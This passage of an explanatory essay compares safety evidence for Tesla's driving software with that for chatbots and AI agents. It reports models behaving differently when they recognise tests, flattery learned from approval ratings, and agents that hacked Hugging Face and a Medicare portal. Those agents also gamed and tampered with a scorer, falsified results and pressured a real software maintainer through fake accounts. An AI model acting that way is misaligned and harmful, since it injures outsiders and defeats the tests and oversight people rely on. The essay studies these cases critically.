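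Chatbots also change as often as cars do. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. A hospital could spend six months testing an assistant and then find that the supplier has replaced the model it runs on.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a large, well-graded test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by the American company Anthropic, considered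 whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. But Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

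Several experiments have examined whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models that they had trained not to break rules in secret. Removing the models' remarks about being tested raised covert rule-breaking from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*. Adding such remarks in other runs lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

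A small test on a newer model found a bigger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing lowered its rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author did the work in a couple of days, using one task, and calls the results very tentative.

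At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning or restriction partway through a long task, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose greatly improved its behaviour when the stated purpose was correct and greatly worsened it when the stated purpose was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence described the benchmark as measuring behaviour.

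A test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and nobody can yet say by how much. According to Anthropic's safety documentation, Mythos 5.2's internal awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audits, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says the documentation offers almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the choices. Similarly, after two models did well in AISI's tests of whether they would undermine safety research, AISI said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

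A made-up example shows why this is worse than having too few tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but never in real use. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in one run in 100 when it doesn't. The tests will show misbehaviour in one run in 2,500, a twenty-fifth of the rate in real use. Running 30 million tests would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate, just as more miles can't correct for FSD drivers avoiding the rain.

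Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI test of its cyber skills, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

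Software in cars can also detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut pollution only during emissions tests. Engineers designed that software to detect tests, whereas chatbots have become able to recognise them without anyone trying to teach them to. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also study real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

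### Harm that chatbot companies can count, and data that carmakers withhold

Some chatbot harms are easier to count than others. It is usually clear whether an agent broke into someone else's computer, but whether a summary of a witness statement is good enough may be a matter of opinion, as Relins and Birks argue. Chatbot companies also have a written record of most of what their models do. OpenAI has used its records to estimate how many users show signs of a mental-health emergency.

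Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest such search, a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of an internet connection, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

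The 481 million transcripts are 16 times as many as the 30 million conversations in the example, so a search on that scale is possible when the harm is well defined and leaves a trace. But four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a rate of harm for ordinary users, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training, and in many of them the model probably lacked the internet access it needed to break into anything. Searches also miss incidents. An earlier one, covering about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

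Car safety is harder to check in practice than in principle. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the agency's data alone. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information. The reports also leave out most dangerous events that don't end in a crash. For example, the senators cite a news report that five Waymos blocked emergency workers during a shooting, an incident that would not change Waymo's injury figures.

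NHTSA says it designed the reports to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, vehicle counts, crash severity, road type and driving conditions, along with the data behind any public claim about safety. Tesla already publishes its mileage by road type, but it would also have to match those miles to weather and traffic, which it says it cannot yet do.

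## How drivers and chatbot users come to rely on AI

FSD's collision figures depend partly on how well the driver watches the road. Drivers tend to watch less closely as they get used to software that rarely goes wrong. Chatbot users often can't tell when an answer is wrong, even if they read it carefully, and they may prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

### Why people stop watching a car that rarely makes mistakes

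Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day will have to correct it about once a month. The rest of the time, looking at a phone for five seconds has no consequences, so the driver gradually comes to believe it is safe. If engineers make the software ten times better, the same driver will see a mistake only about once a year.

Better software can therefore make the car and driver more dangerous together. Suppose the driver of the first car misses one mistake in 100, which leaves one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. If the driver of the improved car pays so little attention that they miss one in five, there will be one every 50,000 miles. If they miss only one in 20, the improvement still helps, because there will be one every 200,000 miles.

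The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that people using Volvo's Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start (*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

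### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. Those 489 also included 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD, so the findings apply only to Autopilot. The remaining 467 crashes injured 54 people and killed 14.

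All 14 deaths happened in a group of 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry that was turning across the road. For 109 of these crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

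| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Five seconds is more than enough to stop on a dry road, even at 60 miles an hour. But in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. Autopilot gave drivers little warning. In the crashes that NHTSA had examined by June 2022, it gave up control less than a second before impact on average, Fortune (2022) reported.

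Another 111 crashes happened after drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and a firm enough turn of the wheel cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver's turn of the wheel. Other carmakers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust it too much. (The other 145 crashes happened when cars lost their grip, for example on wet roads.)

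This is strong evidence of how the crashes happened, but it can't show how many of them Autopilot caused. Drivers who looked up in time and braked don't appear in the data. People driving without Autopilot also hit things they should have seen, and the analysis has no figures for them. A hazard is also easier to spot on video when you know the car is about to hit it. Tesla did accept that its controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising, and in December 2023 it recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings.

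### Warnings that drivers learn to satisfy

A car has to measure a driver's attention indirectly, and for years Autopilot did so using only a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. It could therefore warn a driver who was watching the road with a still hand on the wheel, and a driver reading a phone could prevent the warning by nudging the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies. In the second, researchers lent a 2020 Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used Autopilot. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

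Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate of escalated warnings, which followed if the driver didn't respond, fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road and did other things more often than before, so the drop in escalated warnings didn't mean that they were paying more attention.

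The study had only 14 drivers, so its exact percentages may not apply to Tesla owners generally. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out of Autopilot. The cabin camera in Tesla's current cars is a stricter check on attention than the wheel sensor, but a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

Tesla has published more recent figures for FSD, covering 513 million lane changes in North America between October and December 2025. Only 2.5 per cent, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds after an attention warning of any kind, and 0.6 per cent, or about 3 million, came within seven seconds after a request to look at the road.

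Tesla's figures show that drivers rarely set off an alarm just before FSD changed lanes. But the number of alarms depends on how long Tesla lets drivers look away before the car warns them, so it doesn't measure how many drivers were ready to take over. If Tesla allowed another second, the percentages would fall even if nobody's behaviour changed. Tesla also gives no matching figure for manual driving. These limits matter because Tesla used the figures to support its request that European regulators let FSD start a lane change even while an attention warning is showing.

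Tesla's data on where drivers look are more useful. In the five seconds before a lane change to the right, 92 per cent of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, such as a glance at a mirror, compared with 81 per cent of those driving manually. For changes to the left, the figures were 92 and 91 per cent. But the data came from Tesla's European engineering cars, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla says drives by people without safety training gave consistent results.

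FSD may also make it easier to stay alert. On highways, Tesla recorded a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as in manual driving. That is plausible, since steering for hours is tiring. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, which weakens this comparison as it does Tesla's collision figures.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Chatbot developers have a similar measurement problem. They want answers that are good for the user, but it is much easier to record whether the user liked them. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use those ratings in training.

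Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to spend her savings on opening a café in a street that already has four. One possible answer warns her about the competition, and another calls the idea brave and brilliant. Say the warning scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while the praise scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.8 for approval. If approval has a weight of w in the total and accuracy has the rest, the scores are:

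Warning: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.9 − 0.4w

Praise: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.5 + 0.3w

The warning scores higher than the praise until w reaches about 0.57, after which the praise scores higher. Since training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, a change in the weights can lead an honest model to start flattering users, even if no one intended it.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

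OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before release and decided to trust the users. The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because people tend to like being flattered.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since said it will treat personality problems in a model as a reason to block its release.

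### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a mental-health emergency or an unhealthy attachment when they use ChatGPT. The percentages in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, in line with the total Dataconomy (2025) reported at the time.

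| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People each week |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. If the percentages still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the first two rows would each represent 1.8 million people. The percentages may not hold, since both the models and their users have changed.

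The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people in crisis talk to whoever is available, and a chatbot is available at any hour. OpenAI also warns that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it detects them can greatly change the totals.

How the chatbot replies to these users matters more than how many of them there are. If one in 100 of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 65 per cent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Those estimates depend on the company's own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply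 was acceptable.

Long conversations are a particular concern because people who rely on a chatbot emotionally probably have more of them. OpenAI had earlier said its safeguards needed strengthening in such conversations. By October it reported over 95 per cent reliability on a set of long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Researchers have to change how much people use chatbots to find out whether chatbots cause loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services.

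Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect that would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants were free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not differ significantly between the groups.

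About 84 per cent of these participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots take the place of small exchanges with other people. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

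The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, though a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

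*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The paper reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who chose to use it for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers assigned only the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice, not how long people used it, so the heavier users may have differed in other ways. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

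Surveys have the same difficulty with cause and effect. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice, 33 per cent had used it as a companion and about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives or something else explains both.

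### Evidence that chatbots help some people

Many users say chatbots help them. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 59 per cent of Americans who use AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that it gives them the support they need. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10 per cent said chatbots had made them less lonely and 5 per cent said more lonely. Another 45 per cent had noticed no change, and most of the rest had never used one. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term, and may have helped prevent suicides.

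These benefits are probably real for some people, especially those with nobody else to talk to. But users' own reports have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, because a flattering chatbot can feel supportive. More than a third of the companion users in the Elon survey said their chatbot agreed with them too much, according to Imagining the Digital Future. So some users notice the flattery, but the survey doesn't show how many others miss it.

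### Who can catch a mistake, and when

Almost any driver can see within seconds that a car is heading for a lorry, and in a Level 2 car only the driver can correct the mistake. In most of the Autopilot crashes with timing data, the driver had enough time to react but wasn't paying attention. Better driver monitoring could prevent some of these crashes, because a driver who looks up can usually tell what to do.

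The woman with the café has weeks to think about the chatbot's answer, but she asked because she didn't know whether the idea was good. She may not find out until her savings are gone, and even then she could blame the weather or the landlord. The effect on loneliness is even harder to notice. Researchers can detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation by comparing hundreds of people, but hardly anyone would notice it in their own life.

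ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, much as a Tesla reminds its driver to watch the road. A break might help someone who spends too much time with a chatbot, but it won't help a user judge her business plan. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes won't help her either, because she still won't know which sentence is wrong.

An accountant or a friend who has run a restaurant might tell her that the advice was bad. Other people can correct a chatbot's mistakes, which passengers can rarely do in a car, but only if the user talks to them. If chatbots replace some of those conversations, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, users will have fewer chances to find out about bad advice. The developer can correct the model for everyone. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

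People who supervise AI agents can become less attentive, and they can also fail to understand what they are approving. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions will probably read the next request less carefully, just as a driver may watch the road less closely when the car hasn't made a mistake for months. If the request is computer code, they may not understand it even if they read it carefully.

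## Deliberate misuse and unrequested actions

A driving model controls one vehicle, so anyone who wants to hurt people with it has to get that vehicle close to them. A chatbot produces text, images and code, which its user can send to strangers or run on someone else's computer. An agent can send or run these itself. People have used these abilities for fraud, sexual abuse and hacking. In 2026 agents also attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

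### Fraud and sexual images

A scam email works better if it mentions the victim's job or recent activities, which used to take a fraudster time to look up. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had language models do the research and write the emails. Of the recipients, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so these figures are rough.

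An expert who spends half an hour on each fraudulent email needs 500 hours to write a thousand, while a chatbot could write them overnight. Nobody knows how much fraud chatbots have caused, because victims rarely find out whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them.

Sexual images are easier to count, at least when people post them publicly. xAI's chatbot Grok generated over a million sexualised images, including altered pictures of minors, according to *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, another machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database. Former xAI employees criticised the company for weakening its safety measures, reportedly with Elon Musk's encouragement.

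This abuse doesn't require a general-purpose model. Websites with software that only makes fake nude pictures were popular before Grok could make them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. Grok made the abuse more convenient because xAI had put it inside a social network where people already posted photos of themselves.

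### Cyberattacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer systems. The company described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

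Claude sometimes reported that it had obtained passwords, but they did not work. Such hallucinations make chatbots less useful to honest people, but here they gave the targets some protection. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

Anthropic could close the group's accounts and warn the victims because Claude runs on computers the company can monitor. It could not have done so if the attackers had downloaded an open model and run it themselves. Defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a more capable model helps both sides. Which side gains more depends partly on how fast people install security fixes.

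### Whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's o3 beat most experts at finding faults in virology procedures, but AI advice may not help someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

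So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished from five to ten, chance could have explained the gap. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

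Models have improved much since then, and the evidence about newer ones comes mostly from their developers. Anthropic has one risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. A company can do this as a precaution, without proof that the model could help a novice build a weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

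If a model has learned dangerous information, the developer depends on filters to block the answers. Those filters can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that month and raised its risk rating for known kinds of weapons, though to no higher than "low". Specialised biology models, which may help experts more than novices, often have no safeguards.

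### How people can misuse a car

In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep did not drive itself, but the same kind of attack could work on a car that does, and a criminal who broke into the software update system might reach a whole fleet. An attack on a fleet is probably the most dangerous way to misuse driving software, but it would take rare skill, and the company could fix the vulnerability once it knew about it.

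Anyone with a car can drive it into a crowd, and driving software doesn't make this easier. The software is designed to avoid pedestrians, so a driver who wants to hit them has to override it. A robotaxi passenger can choose little more than the destination, and the company has a record of who booked the ride.

On 1 January 2025 a soldier set off an explosion in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. ChatGPT may have made little difference, since he could have used a search engine, but he could ask it for help with his plan, which he could not do with the truck's driving software.

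### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark that measured their maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them.

About 1,200 of the agents contacted one another through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) traces the message board to a single agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had found a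 way to cheat that would produce the flag for any task.

The agents kept going because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. They spent days trying to disguise the cheating as honest work or to tamper with the scorer. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. The investigators also found that motive, but less often.

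The agents took data from Hugging Face and tried to get deeper into its systems. Greenblatt does not give the full extent of the damage, because the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it had been contained and the FBI had been alerted. California has since sued OpenAI.

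The agents' behaviour fits one part of Bengio and Russell's argument but fits less well with another. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could hack, but they pursued the score it gave them to earn. This is the same kind of mistake that made GPT-4o flatter people for their approval. Russell also expects agents to resist being switched off, but at Hugging Face some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. Russell could reply that this served the group's goal, and that an agent preserves itself only when doing so helps. Even so, survival mattered less to these agents than the usual examples suggest.

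The evidence on deception is mixed. The agents deliberately falsified results in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the falsified results the investigators saw were obvious trials of the technique. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious.

### The Medicare portal

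In the Australian case, OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then hacked into a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes statistics.

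The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or set up a way to return. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) notes that the portal holds non-sensitive information. So the direct harm seems to have been small, although Australian investigations were still under way when Coker reported the incident in September.

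There is less evidence about the cause here than in the Hugging Face case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had tried different techniques to get the information. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which may explain why it did not stop when it was blocked. A person refused data by one agency would normally look for another public source or ask for permission.

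Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Many companies now use agents for this kind of research, and few of them could search their records as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

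### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

AISI's test also involved hacking. Claude Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

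By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and 10 runs went wrong, which means Mythos 5 was responsible for all but one. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) records no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

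During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation with simulated tools. When a model works on a long task, software regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test.

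After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. A model that weighed harm to other people would have responded to the facts about who would suffer.

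Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers keep. All of the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing tasks. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

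They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
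| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

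### How this differs from running a red light

When a Tesla runs a red light, the driving network is performing its intended task badly. It may have missed the signal or misjudged which lane the signal applied to. It can't respond to a closed road by changing the traffic lights or sending the police a false report. In all three agent incidents, a model met an obstacle and looked for another way to reach its goal through systems outside its task.

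Some rule-breaking is also useful on the road. The Tesla that briefly entered an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle did what a sensible driver would do. People value the same resourcefulness in agents, since an agent that gave up at the first error message would be no use for fixing software. Teaching a network which rules it may bend is difficult in both cases, but it is harder for an agent because a driving network has to learn the rules of the road, while an agent may have to deal with a website's terms of use, a company's spending limits and criminal law within a few hours.

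The car's violations have done more harm so far. NHTSA's red-light investigation began with reports of 23 injuries, while accounts of the three agent incidents include no injuries. Red-light violations are also easier to notice. A driver can brake, and a witness at the junction can see what happened, whereas OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had been inside an Australian government server.

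### What a sceptic can say about the three incidents

Two of the three incidents happened because people asked models to hack, switched off the safeguards and failed to contain the models. The blame therefore falls on the containment. AISI has accepted much of this, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave well. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly describe these cases as familiar security failures with familiar remedies.

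The four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts all happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real system under those conditions may be following its instructions as it understood them. Ordinary users don't give chatbots hacking challenges, so these incidents may be weak evidence about everyday use.

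The Medicare breach is the best evidence against this view, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. In experiments, Mythos 5 continued after receiving the correct facts, which also weakens the defence that it was simply confused. The most obvious remedy, cutting off internet access, works for a test but not for an agent whose owner wants it to book a flight. Agents in everyday use have their safeguards on, which may make a large difference, but it is hard to tell how large from cases in which the safeguards were off.

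These incidents may not have been a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues say requires ability, tendency and opportunity. They are good evidence of a tendency to undermine oversight, at least in models under pressure to finish a difficult task. People's mistakes gave the agents the opportunity. The agents were able to break into other organisations' computers, but apparently could not keep people from stopping them, since AISI did so within about an hour of noticing the problem.

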